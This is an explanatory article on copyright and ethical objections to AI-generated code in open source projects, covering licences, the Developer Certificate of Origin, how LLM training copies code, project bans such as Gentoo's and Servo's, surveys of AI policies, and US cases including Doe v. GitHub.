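# Copyright and ethical objections to AI-generated code in open source projects

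## How open source projects accept code and how language models learn from it

Anyone may read, change and pass on open source software, because its authors have published the source code under a licence that allows it. Outsiders write a good deal of this software. For example, someone may fix a bug in a program they use and send the fix to a maintainer, who has the authority to accept or reject it. Contributors can now produce such changes with a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on very large amounts of text and code to predict, and so generate, more of it. Some projects ban code made this way, including the Linux distribution Gentoo and QEMU, a program that emulates one kind of computer on another. Two of the reasons such projects give are that the models' makers used other people's code without permission or outside its licence terms, and that using the models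 supports harmful conduct.

Judging those reasons requires some knowledge of what copyright covers in a program, what contributors promise when they submit code, and what happens to a source file during model training.

### Copyright in code, and what a licence adds

Copyright protects the way a programmer has written a program, not what the program does. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Computer Programs*, protection covers a program's copyrightable expression but not its ideas, program logic, algorithms, systems or methods. The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) makes the same distinction and requires a program to be original, meaning its author's own intellectual creation, regardless of its quality. The EU's Court of Justice applied the rule in *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), holding that a program's functionality, its programming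 language and the format of its data files are not protected expression. So a programmer may study how a sorting routine works and write a new one that does the same job. Copying the routine's text and renaming the variables can still infringe copyright, because the author's rights extend to alterations.

Article 4 of the directive requires the rightholder's permission to reproduce a program permanently or temporarily, in part or in whole, to translate or alter it, or to distribute it to the public. Exceptions cover, for example, a lawful user who runs the program as intended or studies how it behaves. The rights exist as soon as someone writes the code, without registration or a copyright notice.

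A licence is the author's standing permission to do some of these things, usually on conditions. The simplest common one is the MIT licence, which is permissive, meaning that it allows almost any reuse. The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* lets anyone use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software. The only condition is that the copyright notice and the permission notice must appear in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". A company can therefore put MIT code into a closed product if it includes those notices.

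The GNU General Public License (GPL) is a copyleft licence, one that requires distributed derivative works to carry the same terms. The Linux kernel uses version 2. The text in SPDX's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*, an entry in a standard catalogue of licences, leaves running the program unrestricted and attaches these conditions to copying, changing and distributing it:

- Anyone who passes on source code must publish a copyright notice and a warranty disclaimer on each copy, keep the existing licence notices intact and include the licence itself.
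- Anyone who distributes a modified version must mark the changed files with the fact and date of the change. They must also license the whole work, at no charge and to everyone, under the GPL. An interactive program must normally show a short notice of its terms when it starts.
- Anyone who distributes an executable must supply the complete source code with it, or a written offer, good for at least three years, to supply the source for no more than the cost of copying. (A non-commercial distributor who received such an offer may simply pass it along.)
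- Nobody may impose further restrictions on recipients, and a person who breaks the terms loses the licence.

A GPL project can therefore include MIT code if it keeps the notice, but an MIT project that includes GPL code can no longer offer the combined program on MIT terms alone. The GPL's advice in that case is to write to the author for permission. Maintainers need to know what terms a contribution came under as well as whether it works.

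### One patch, from author to release

Suppose a developer finds a bug in the Linux driver for a network card. She writes a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add, with a message explaining why. She posts it to the networking developers' mailing list, then revises and reposts it until others stop objecting. A maintainer responsible for network drivers adds the patch to his own copy of the kernel source. The networking maintainer pulls it into her copy, and Linus Torvalds, the only person who can merge into the main repository, pulls it from there. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* says that new features are merged during a window of about two weeks, followed by six to ten weeks of fixes before the release. Distributions then package the kernel and deliver it to their users, each of whom receives a GPL licence from the original authors.

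Kernel developers call this arrangement a chain of trust, and they need one because a typical release contains about 13,000 sets of changes. Torvalds himself picked 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38. For the rest, he relied on the maintainers below him, who relied on others in turn. Nobody near the top of the chain can know where each line came from, so the project keeps a record at the bottom of each patch, in a line that reads "Signed-off-by" followed by a name and an email address.

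QEMU's *Code provenance* describes the sign-off process in detail. The patch's author adds the first sign-off line. The maintainer who accepts the patch must check that the right sign-offs are there and then add another, noting any changes he has made in square brackets. Contributors need not use their legal name, but they may not be anonymous. A separate "Reviewed-by" line records that someone read the patch and found the code acceptable, but does not cover where the code came from.

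In June 2025 Markus Armbruster posted the fifth version of Daniel Berrangé's *docs* patch, which added the ban on AI-generated code to QEMU's documentation. The patch carried Berrangé's sign-off as author, three "Reviewed-by" lines from other developers, and Armbruster's sign-off as the person passing it on. In the discussion that followed, Michael Tsirkin, another developer, drew on the distinction between expressive and functional code to ask for an exception for mechanical clean-ups. If someone changes a function's definition and an LLM then updates every call to it, he argued, only the original change is expressive. Kevin Wolf wondered why anyone needed an LLM for that, since conventional tools had long done such work reliably.

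### What a sign-off certifies

The sign-off line is shorthand for a longer statement, the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The DCO dates from the early 2000s, when the company SCO Group claimed in litigation that its code had gone into Linux without its permission. According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, the kernel's maintainers wanted to make it explicit that contributors trusted each other to have the right to submit their code, and to document who had submitted what. The certificate has four clauses. A contributor who signs off certifies that (a), (b) or (c) is true of the contribution, but doesn't have to say which.

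Clause (a) covers the contributor's own work. She certifies that she created the contribution "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the open source licence indicated in the file.

Clause (b) covers work based on earlier code, such as a function adapted from an MIT-licensed library. She certifies that, to the best of her knowledge, the earlier code is covered by an appropriate open source licence. She also certifies that this licence gives her the right to submit the code, with any modifications, under the same licence (or under a different one, if she has permission).

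Clause (c) covers a contribution that a developer passes along from someone else. That person must have given it to her directly and certified (a), (b) or (c), and she must not have modified it.

Clause (d), added later, covers the record of the contribution, not rights in the code. The contributor agrees that the contribution and her sign-off are public, and that the project may keep and redistribute the record indefinitely.

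The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" appears only in clause (b), where it qualifies the statement about the earlier work's licence. In clause (a), the contributor states without qualification that she has the right to submit the code. The certificate covers code from three sources: the contributor herself, earlier work under a known licence, and another person who has certified it. LLM output does not fit neatly into any of these, which is why QEMU argues that nobody can credibly sign it off. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* instead forbids AI tools from adding the sign-off line and makes the human who adds it fully responsible.

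The Linux Foundation describes the DCO as a one-way statement by the contributor, not a contract or a licence. The project gets the same rights in the contribution as everyone else gets under the project's licence, which developers call "inbound == outbound". QEMU's maintainers must check that the sign-off line is present, but they have no general way to check that it is true. The line gives the project a named person to contact if something turns out to be wrong.

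Some projects ask contributors to sign over their copyright. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the non-profit behind the GPL, has traditionally done this for the programs it owns. In *Why the FSF Gets Copyright Assignments from Contributors*, the law professor Eben Moglen gives two reasons. First, registering a copyright brings large procedural advantages in US courts, and registration needs good records. Second, only the copyright holder can generally enforce the licence, so if a program has many authors, all of them need to cooperate. (According to a 2025 note on the same page, users may have their own legal means of obtaining source code, but the copyright holder is still best placed to enforce the licence.) Where appropriate, the FSF also asks for a disclaimer from the programmer's employer, who might otherwise own the code.

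Under the DCO, by contrast, contributors keep their copyrights, as the Software Freedom Law Center pointed out when the compiler project GCC changed its rules. GCC required contributors to assign their copyrights to the FSF until 2021, when its steering committee relaxed the requirement. Contributors can now sign off under the DCO instead, although the FSF prefers an assignment for large contributions, and small changes need neither. The text editor Emacs still requires assignment for anything non-trivial, according to GNU Emacs' *Copyright Assignment*. Contributors can assign a copyright only if they hold one, whereas a sign-off requires only the right to submit the code, which they can have even when somebody else owns it.

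### What training does with a source file

To train an LLM, a developer first downloads public repositories, books, web pages and other material, which puts a complete copy of every file on the developer's machines. The developer then filters and reformats the material, which usually means making more copies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) cites a 2022 Google model whose training set held more than two billion documents.

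Neural networks work on numbers, so the next step converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A line such as "return total;" becomes a few integers. The conversion loses little or nothing of the file's content, since the table that maps text to integers can also map them back.

The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the computer loads batches of token sequences into memory, which makes another, temporary copy. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The aim is to make the sum of log P(token | preceding tokens) as large as possible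 over the whole collection. If thousands of files contain "for (i = 0; i <" followed by "n", training raises the probability of "n" after that sequence.

The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates model weights with a toy model that predicts a company's sales from its advertising budget. The model might start with the guess "sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000" and, after training on past figures, arrive at "sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500". The past figures determined the two new numbers, but nobody could recover a particular month's sales from them. An LLM has billions of such numbers, so it can store far more information. Its developers want it to learn general patterns, but it can also store some training text in a form that lets it reproduce the text nearly word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Whether weights that have memorised a file amount to a copy of that file is legally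 disputed, and the question matters more when a developer publishes the weights for others to download.

To generate code, the model takes a prompt and produces a list of probabilities for the next token. The system picks one of the likelier tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In this basic form, the system does not look up any source file, which counts against the idea that an LLM pastes together snippets from a database. It also means that the output comes with no record of where the code came from and under what terms (its provenance). Some products do fetch documents and copy them into the prompt before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

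Copying can therefore happen during collection and curation, training, retrieval and output, the same stages into which the U.S. Copyright Office divides the subject. The evidence of copying is stronger at some stages than at others. A downloaded repository is plainly a copy, and so is the temporary copy in memory under the EU directive, which covers temporary reproduction. Whether the weights or the output contain a copy depends on the model and the text. Even where a copy exists, making it may have been lawful, because the law allows some unauthorised copying.

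### Two senses of "unlicensed code"

Critics of LLMs often say that companies trained them on unlicensed code, and the phrase covers two situations.

Many people put code online without a licence. By default, this means the author has given no general permission to copy, alter or distribute it, though readers may assume otherwise. Section 5 of the GPL makes the same point about that licence, stating that "nothing else grants you permission to modify or distribute the Program". A developer who trains on unlicensed code has no licence conditions to comply with, and so needs either the author's consent or an exception in the law, such as fair use in the United States.

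In the other situation, the code has a licence and someone uses it outside the terms. For example, a company might ship MIT code without the notice, or distribute a modified GPL program and withhold the source. The author gave permission, so the argument is about the licence's wording. For language models, it is about whether a set of weights contains a "substantial portion" of an MIT library, and whether a model is a "work based on" the GPL programs in its training data. Someone could answer no to both and still think that training on code with no licence at all was indefensible. Where an exception such as fair use applies, it defeats both complaints in law, because copying that needs no permission cannot breach the terms on which permission was given.

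### Five questions that need separate answers

Whether a model was trained lawfully and whether a given output copies protected code are separate questions, though people who argue about bans tend to treat the answer to one as implying the answer to the other. A model trained unlawfully may still produce a function that resembles nothing in its training data, and a lawfully trained model may reproduce forty lines of somebody's GPL code. The two questions depend on different evidence and usually involve different defendants.

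The third question is who owns the output. Code can have no owner even if it infringes no copyright, because the law may recognise only human authors and no human may have written enough of it. The fourth question is whether a contributor can certify the code, which depends partly on what she knows. Even if the code infringes no copyright, she may have no way to know that, and she must sign the DCO when she submits the patch, before any court has ruled on it.

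The last question is whether it is right to use the model. Even if a court found the training lawful, an author who published code on the understanding that others would credit her could still have a fair grievance. But a breach of licence terms somewhere in a training set of billions of documents does not by itself make it wrong for a volunteer to use the model to fix a typo.

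## What the bans forbid and the reasons they give

Under a ban, a project refuses a contribution because it contains or derives from generated code, and nothing the contributor does afterwards can make it acceptable. Many so-called bans are weaker. Suppose a developer has an LLM write a twenty-line bug fix, then reads every line and tests it. Webpack, a tool that bundles JavaScript files for websites, would consider her patch, because its *AI Usage Policy* allows any tool as long as the contributor reviews all generated code before asking anyone else to. Deno, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, would also consider it, but she would have to disclose her use of AI when proposing the change, according to the policy that Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) quote in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. The video app NewPipe generally prohibits generative AI for new features and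 larger code changes, as Hora and Robbes (2026) report in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*. It might accept her small fix, but the browser engine Servo would refuse it.

Webpack forbids unreviewed submissions, Deno requires disclosure and NewPipe has a partial limit. A partial limit can also single out an activity or a kind of tool. The database project DuckDB wants humans to write all comments, and rust-analyzer, a tool for Rust programmers, accepts generated code but not pull requests (proposed changes) opened by autonomous agents. Projects often combine such rules, but those that require contributors to take ownership of their code don't always require disclosure. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library, tell contributors to take ownership of every line and to remove any tag that credits an LLM as co-author. One of the four ready-made policies in ai-policy.dev's *AI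 Contribution Policies* likewise requires full ownership and forbids disclosure notes.

A review rule deals with careless code, but it doesn't address the objection that using a model trained on GPL code is wrong, however carefully it's done. Disclosure does a little more. Hora and colleagues point out that it helps a project vet old contributions later if a model turns out to have repeated its training text nearly word for word.

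### Gentoo's decision

Gentoo's ban began with Michał Górny's *RFC* (2024), a message he sent to fellow developers on 27 February. He proposed banning the use of ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and similar tools to create ebuilds (the scripts that tell Gentoo how to build a package), code, documentation, messages or bug reports. He limited the proposal to Gentoo's own content because, he wrote, Gentoo could do little about upstream projects that used LLMs.

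Górny gave three reasons. On copyright, he called the legal status of generated content unclear and said that companies had trained nearly all LLMs on huge amounts of copyrighted material without caring about violations. He saw "a good risk" that the tools would produce material Gentoo could not legally use. He inferred this risk from how the models were trained, but a claim about their output needs its own evidence.

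On quality, he thought LLMs were very good at producing plausible nonsense. He granted that a careful person could get good help from one, but argued that Gentoo could not rely on all its contributors to know the risks.

Górny's ethical objections also began with copyright, this time as evidence of how AI companies behave. The proposal therefore treats copyright as both a legal risk to Gentoo and a complaint against the companies. Proving that a patch copied nothing would remove the legal risk for that patch but would not answer the complaint. Górny added that the AI boom wasted energy, gave employers an excuse for layoffs, increased the exploitation of IT workers, made the internet worse and helped spammers and scammers. He also argued, more positively, that "made by real people" would be a good selling point for a distribution that had always served users the mainstream ones neglected.

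In *Re*, a reply on the same list, Robin Johnson (2024) agreed that Gentoo had to address the concerns but did not accept that it needed an outright ban. He disclosed that he worked for a cloud company that provided processors for AI.

The Gentoo Council approved the ban unanimously on 14 April 2024, and Górny (2024) announced it two days later in *AI policy approved*. The motion expressly forbids contributing "any content that has been created with the assistance of" AI tools for natural language processing. "Assistance" is broad enough that the ban arguably covers a developer who asks a chatbot to explain an error message and then writes the fix herself. The description of the tools is also broad, since grammar checkers process natural language too. In a later message in the Gentoo archives, a supporter of the policy suggested extending it to all automatically generated content and defining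 which uses would be acceptable.

The motion's second sentence allows the Council to revisit the ban if someone makes a case for a tool that "does not pose copyright, ethical and quality concerns". Read literally, this requires the tool to avoid all three concerns. A model trained only on code whose authors had agreed to that use would resolve much of the copyright concern, but the Council could still keep the ban because of the other two.

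According to heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, an early clarification exempted both AI software packaged for Gentoo and upstream code written with AI help. Gentoo users may therefore run a good deal of generated code, even though Gentoo developers aren't supposed to contribute any. The exemption is practical, since a distribution that refused such upstream code would have to investigate or drop thousands of packages.

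### Wording and scope elsewhere

The operating system NetBSD adopted a ban a month later by adding a paragraph to an existing rule. Under the rule, developers must not commit "tainted code". Before committing somebody else's code, a developer must check that its licence permits import and free distribution, and ask whoever wrote it whether they were the sole authors and whether they copied any other code. NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), a message of 15 May, shows the new paragraph, under which code from an LLM "is presumed to be tainted code" and nobody may commit it without prior written approval from core, the team that mediates disputes and approves large additions.

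The paragraph's placement implies a reason. NetBSD's developers had to ask an author where the code came from, and an LLM can't answer that reliably. NetBSD's rule doesn't mention ethics or quality. It applies only to code, and it sets up a presumption that core can lift. The open source game Veloren appears to have borrowed the wording, judging by the text in Open Source Says No, an online catalogue of AI policies. Veloren's version presumes that generated content is tainted, covers artwork, documentation and translations as well as code, and makes no exception for approved content.

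Servo took its inspiration from Gentoo, according to a co-author of the policy in *Generative AI in Servo* (2025), and the projects Loupe and Amaranth took theirs from Servo. Servo refuses material generated by LLMs "or other probabilistic tools" in code, documentation, pull requests, issues, comments and anything else. Its maintainers give four reasons:

- Contributors submit plausible code that they don't understand and often haven't tested, which wastes reviewers' time.
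- Generated code that seems to work may still be incorrect or insecure, a serious matter in a browser engine.
- Companies trained the models on copyrighted content, and the output "often includes that content verbatim", so a contribution may violate somebody's licence.
- AI tools use unreasonable amounts of energy and water, depend on exploited workers and help employers justify layoffs. Servo's maintainers do not want to perpetuate these harms, "even if only indirectly".

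The third reason includes a factual claim that measurements can test. The fourth would survive if the claim proved false.

During discussion of the policy, a reviewer on Servo's repository suggested limiting the ban to problems the project had experienced, mainly the burden on maintainers, and mentioning the broader issues only to raise awareness. Servo adopted the full ban anyway. In 2025 its steering committee voted for two proposals to relax the ban, which the co-author called a mistake. The original ban was still in place in October 2026, according to Open Source Says No.

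Projects differ most on uses of an LLM that leave no generated text in the contribution. Servo's maintainers warn that chatbots often answer questions about Servo wrongly, but they do not forbid asking. AFNix's *AI Usage Policy*, which covers the projects AFNix hosts, tolerates using a model to summarise documentation, assist a disabled contributor or help with debugging, provided no creative generated content ends up in the work. The maintainers of stb, a set of small C libraries, refuse even code and bug reports that an AI has reviewed or analysed.

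| Policy | Code | Documentation | Bug reports | Research and debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Refused | Refused | Refused | Unclear ("assistance") |
| NetBSD | Refused unless core approves | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Servo | Refused | Refused | Refused | Questions allowed, with a warning |
| AFNix | Refused | Refused | Not specified | Tolerated |
| stb | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused for submitted code and reports |

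The risk of copying somebody's code gives a project a reason to refuse generated patches, but hardly a reason to refuse a bug report that the reporter checked with a chatbot. A rule as broad as stb's needs another justification, such as wasted time or an objection to the tools themselves.

### How common bans are

A minority of written AI policies are bans, and most popular projects seem to have no written policy. Hora and colleagues studied the 2,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) that had at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026. They searched each repository's contribution guidelines, AI policy files and instructions for coding agents, then read the matches by hand. They found policies in 245 repositories and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel and the programming language Zig.

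Of the 281 policies, 234 (83.3%) permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 42 (14.9%) forbade it. Only 15 forbade AI for every kind of contribution. Even if all 42 bans on code came from the 2,000 popular repositories, only about 2% of those repositories would have one. Far more policies set conditions, with 67.3% requiring a high level of human involvement and 48.8% requiring disclosure. More projects forbade AI in comments and discussions (78) than in code, so some allow it in code but not in discussions.

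The 2% figure needs some care because maintainers of a project without a policy may still reject generated code case by case. The search also covered only certain files on GitHub, so it could miss a policy that a project keeps on a wiki, as Gentoo does.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied fewer projects in more depth. They started from the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub, removed those that were not software, and found 37 projects with explicit rules on AI contributions. They added 30 more by following links from the discussions behind those rules to other projects' policies. The resulting 67 were 58 repositories and nine communities, such as foundations. The study covers their policies as they stood in February 2026.

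Two of the researchers independently coded every project, and the third settled remaining disagreements. They assigned each project to one of three orientations according to its dominant reasoning:

- Fourteen projects (20.9%) were prohibitionist, meaning that they treated some AI input as a risk that review could not absorb.
- Forty (59.7%) admitted AI input under special conditions, such as disclosure or human accountability.
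- Thirteen (19.4%) applied their ordinary quality standards whatever tool the contributor had used.

The two coders' agreement on these labels was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.742, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some labels are still open to dispute, mostly those on the border between the second and third groups. The groups also don't neatly separate projects that prohibit AI input from those that don't. Of the forty projects in the middle group, 43% excluded some class of AI input, such as fully generated pull requests.

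Yang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate how common each kind of policy is. They followed links from one policy to another, which is a sensible way to find rare documents but favours policies that other projects cite. Projects probably cite a striking ban more often than a dull paragraph about disclosure. The study therefore does not show that a fifth of open source projects ban AI.

On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No listed 22 projects as banning AI contributions, but their rules differ a good deal in strictness. The maintainers of pdfcpu, a PDF tool, refuse only contributions "created substantially by AI tools", whereas stb's rule forbids all AI help. Visitors to Open Source Says No can suggest a GitHub repository for an automated check, so the list depends partly on their interests. The Slopfree Software Index includes only projects that have taken steps to reject AI.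 Its compilers explain that news coverage shows only the other side, which is a fair reason to keep such a list, but it can't be used to calculate how common rejection is.

The classifications also go out of date. Hora and colleagues quoted the search engine Meilisearch as an example of a disclosure rule in September 2026. By 11 November the catalogue listed the project as having a ban, quoting its refusal to consider generated content in "external contributions", which seems to leave Meilisearch's own staff free to use AI. In the other direction, the maintainers of the game engine Bevy voted for a full ban over quality, ethics and legal risk, then dropped it.

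In the earlier study by Hora and Robbes, 22% of 118 policies discouraged AI, compared with the 14.9% that forbade it in code a few months later. These percentages can't show whether bans became rarer. The 22% included NewPipe's partial limit and a statement from the social network Mastodon that it did "not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, and the later sample was larger and differently composed.

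### Which reasons projects give

Across all AI policies, quality appears to matter more than copyright. For *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), the analyst firm RedMonk rated how strongly each policy stressed quality, copyright and ethics, and found that most put reviewers' workload and code quality first. The survey grew from 32 organisations to 86 as readers sent in more policies. RedMonk rated a concern "high" if the policy explicitly named it as a main motivation, returned to it several times or based its core requirements on it. RedMonk acknowledges that other researchers might rate the same texts differently, and a project could get a "medium" for copyright just by requiring the usual DCO sign-off.

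That result describes policies in general, most of which allow AI, but legal reasons seem to matter more among projects that ban it. Yang and colleagues found that these projects excluded generated code because its provenance was uncertain, whereas projects that allowed it made the contributor responsible for checking. QEMU's ban, for instance, is based on doubts about whether anyone can certify such code. elementary's *Generative AI Policy*, which covers an operating system's code, documentation, issues and artwork, lists concerns about quality and two legal objections: that nobody can claim copyright in the output, and that nobody can be sure the output complies with other people's copyrights and licences.

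Some bans have nothing to do with copyright or ethics. The photo manager Immich asks people not to submit AI-generated pull requests because they need too much back-and-forth. A popular list of add-ons for Anthropic's model Claude stopped taking AI-assisted submissions because too many were arriving. The catalogue Open Source Says No lists both alongside Servo and QEMU, so its total is a poor measure of support for the objections about training or harm.

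Ethical reasons are harder to count. Yang and colleagues sorted maintainers' concerns into seven areas, including provenance and licensing. None of the areas is for energy use, labour or the conduct of AI companies, although Gentoo and Servo explicitly name such harms. Yang and colleagues studied the problems AI causes during contribution, and objections to the industry don't fit easily into that scope, so their absence from the seven areas is weak evidence that maintainers don't hold them.

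Projects borrow from each other's policies, which makes the stated reasons even harder to tally. The database tool PostgREST reuses Gentoo's sentence almost word for word, and the people involved have mentioned Servo's influence on Loupe and Amaranth. Four projects with related policies may have reached the same view independently and borrowed the wording, or they may have deferred to one developer's argument. A list of reasons also doesn't show which of them the project would act on alone. Gentoo's revision clause is unusually clear on this, because it makes each of the three grounds enough to keep the ban. Servo's maintainers also say they are open to revision, but for tools that reduce the effects on "project health and maintenance burden", and it isn't clear whether such a tool would also have to meet their ethical objection.

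## Whether training on open source code breaks its licences

Written out in full, the argument that companies broke open source licences by training on the code has five premises:

1. Training a model on code involves copying the code.
2. Copying somebody's code requires permission or a legal exception.
3. An open source licence gives permission only on conditions, such as keeping the author's copyright notice.
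4. The companies that trained the models did not meet those conditions.
5. No exception covers the copying.

If all five premises are true, the training infringed copyright. The companies mostly argue about exceptions to copyright, but the premises about licence conditions are also less certain than they appear.

### Which copies the conditions cover

The first two premises are fairly secure. Developers download whole repositories, and few of those are too trivial for copyright to protect, although it may not protect a four-line loop that any programmer would write the same way.

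The licence may not be the only permission an author has given. People who upload code to GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, accept terms of service that let GitHub make incidental copies to provide and improve its service. GitHub can argue that training a coding assistant counts as an improvement. Other companies would need a different argument, because the uploaders made no such agreement with them. If someone copies a GPL program to GitHub from another site, the program's authors haven't agreed to GitHub's terms.

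Licences also differ in which copies their conditions cover. Version 3 of the GPL, published in 2007, lets anyone make and run copies without conditions as long as they don't pass those copies on. So a company can download a GPLv3 program, copy it across a data centre and train on it without breaking the licence. Version 2 is less explicit, but its conditions also mainly concern distribution.

A complaint under the GPL therefore has to identify something the company distributed. If the model runs on the company's own servers, that can only be the output. If the company publishes the weights, the complaint might also cover them, provided they count as a work based on the GPL program. Version 3 doesn't settle whether they do, because it defines modifying a program as copying or adapting it in a way that requires copyright permission, so the answer depends on copyright law.

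The MIT licence may be stricter about private copies, because its notice requirement doesn't exempt copies that stay inside a company. A developer who removes licence files and comments while cleaning the training data has arguably made copies without the notice. A court might find this reading too literal, since the notice is meant to inform recipients and these copies have no recipients.

Training only on permissively licensed code avoids copyleft terms, but most permissive licences still require attribution. BigCode, a research collaboration, trained its 2023 model StarCoder this way. It also published a search tool so that users could check whether generated code matched a training file and find its licence, which leaves attribution to the user.

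### The programmers' lawsuit against GitHub

The main US test of the licence argument is a proposed class action that anonymous programmers filed in November 2022 against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. The suit concerns Copilot and Codex, two coding tools trained on billions of lines of public code. According to the appeal court's opinion, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), the programmers gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim". They alleged that it left out the attribution, copyright notices and licence terms published with the code.

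They did not sue for copyright infringement, perhaps for practical reasons. American authors generally have to register a work before they can sue for infringing it, and few open source developers do. The defendants could also have argued fair use against an infringement claim.

The programmers relied instead on contract law, other state-law claims and section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 federal law. Section 1202(b) forbids people to remove copyright management information, such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms, if they know or should know that this will help someone infringe. Statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. In the original complaint, the programmers assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one offending output, counted three violations per output, and calculated damages of $9 billion.

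Judge Jon Tigar of the federal district court in California dismissed most of the case over two years. He held that federal copyright law displaced several state-law claims, including negligence and unfair competition. In June 2024 he dismissed the DMCA claim. That left two claims for breach of contract, one over the open source licences and one over GitHub allegedly breaking its own terms by selling users' code.

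The licence claim is closer to what open source developers complain about, and it is still undecided. US courts enforce open source licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the attribution terms of one open source licence were conditions, so ignoring them could be copyright infringement as well as breach of contract.

The programmers may find it harder to show that the companies ever accepted the licences. If the training was fair use, the companies didn't need a licence and can say they never agreed to one. But if the programmers could prove agreement some other way, it might still bind the companies, because people can contract to do more than the law requires.

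### Whether removing a notice requires an identical copy

Judge Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim because the programmers had not shown that Copilot's output was identical to their code. In September 2024 he allowed an immediate appeal on whether section 1202(b) requires an identical copy, as Sinatra (2024) explains in *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*. If it does, and Copilot generates forty lines of an MIT-licensed library with one variable renamed and the copyright notice missing, the library's author has no claim under that section, though she might still have one for infringement.

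STM, an association of academic publishers, joined the Authors Guild and two other groups in a brief arguing that that rule conflicted with the statute's wording and purpose, and with treaties the United States has signed. They were particularly worried about text, which is easy to alter. In *Beyond Infringement*, Bersh (2026) read section 1202 as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its licence and other notices too.

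The defendants called the identical-copy rule a straw man. They argued that section 1202(b) requires someone to remove information from an existing work, and that Copilot hadn't done so. Two digital rights groups, EFF and Public Knowledge (2025), filed a brief supporting the defendants. Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work widely read, also filed one, so groups that speak for authors were on both sides.

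The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 11 February 2026 and ruled for the companies on 16 September. It accepted that the programmers had standing to sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But it held that Copilot and Codex don't remove information from a copy of an existing work. Miller wrote for the court that they "create new works that never contained that information".

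The distinction is like that between tearing the copyright page out of a book and typing out a chapter from memory. The typist may well infringe copyright, but hasn't removed a notice. On this view it matters little whether the output is identical or only similar, because a missing notice doesn't prove that anyone removed it. *Doe v. Github* (2026), a brief filed for the defendants by the technology trade group CCIA, acknowledges that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal.

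Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) welcomed the defeat of an attempt to expand a narrow provision into a new source of liability in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. Open source developers were less pleased, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*. Many of them ask only for credit, and section 1202(b) had looked like a remedy for those who lose it.

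CCIA's headline overstates the result by crediting the court with saving AI training. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the training was fair use, whether the output infringed copyright or whether anybody broke a licence. The programmers had also tried to argue that the companies removed notices while preparing the training data, but the court refused to consider this because the programmers had not given it enough notice of the theory, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports. Another plaintiff could still raise it, and a New York judge has already let the news site The Intercept pursue a similar claim against OpenAI.

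### Fair use in the United States

US courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose and character, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character and doesn't merely substitute for the original. The leading rulings on AI training concern books and legal summaries, so how they apply to code is somewhat uncertain.

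In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million others from pirate sites. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was highly transformative and a fair use, and that scanning the purchased books was also fair use. He held that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, and Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup said the case would have been different if they had.

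The piracy part of that ruling has less force for code, because anyone may download a public repository, though this reasoning doesn't cover the leaked proprietary code that some repositories contain. But the programmers suing GitHub do complain about output, so Alsup's ruling wouldn't necessarily protect a company against them.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but much more reluctantly. The thirteen authors lost because they offered almost no evidence that Meta's training harmed the market for their books. Chhabria thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works even if it reproduces none of the originals. Alsup had rejected that theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. The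 authors have since asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing divergent rulings on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

Market harm is harder to show for code that its authors give away. But some companies release a program under the GPL and charge customers who want to use it on other terms, and they lose a fee if such a customer gets an LLM to write an equivalent instead. Even an author who charges nothing may gain users and reputation from a project, and the court in *Jacobsen* recognised that open source licensing can bring economic benefits without payment. A court that accepted Chhabria's theory might count those losses, but the authors would need evidence of them.

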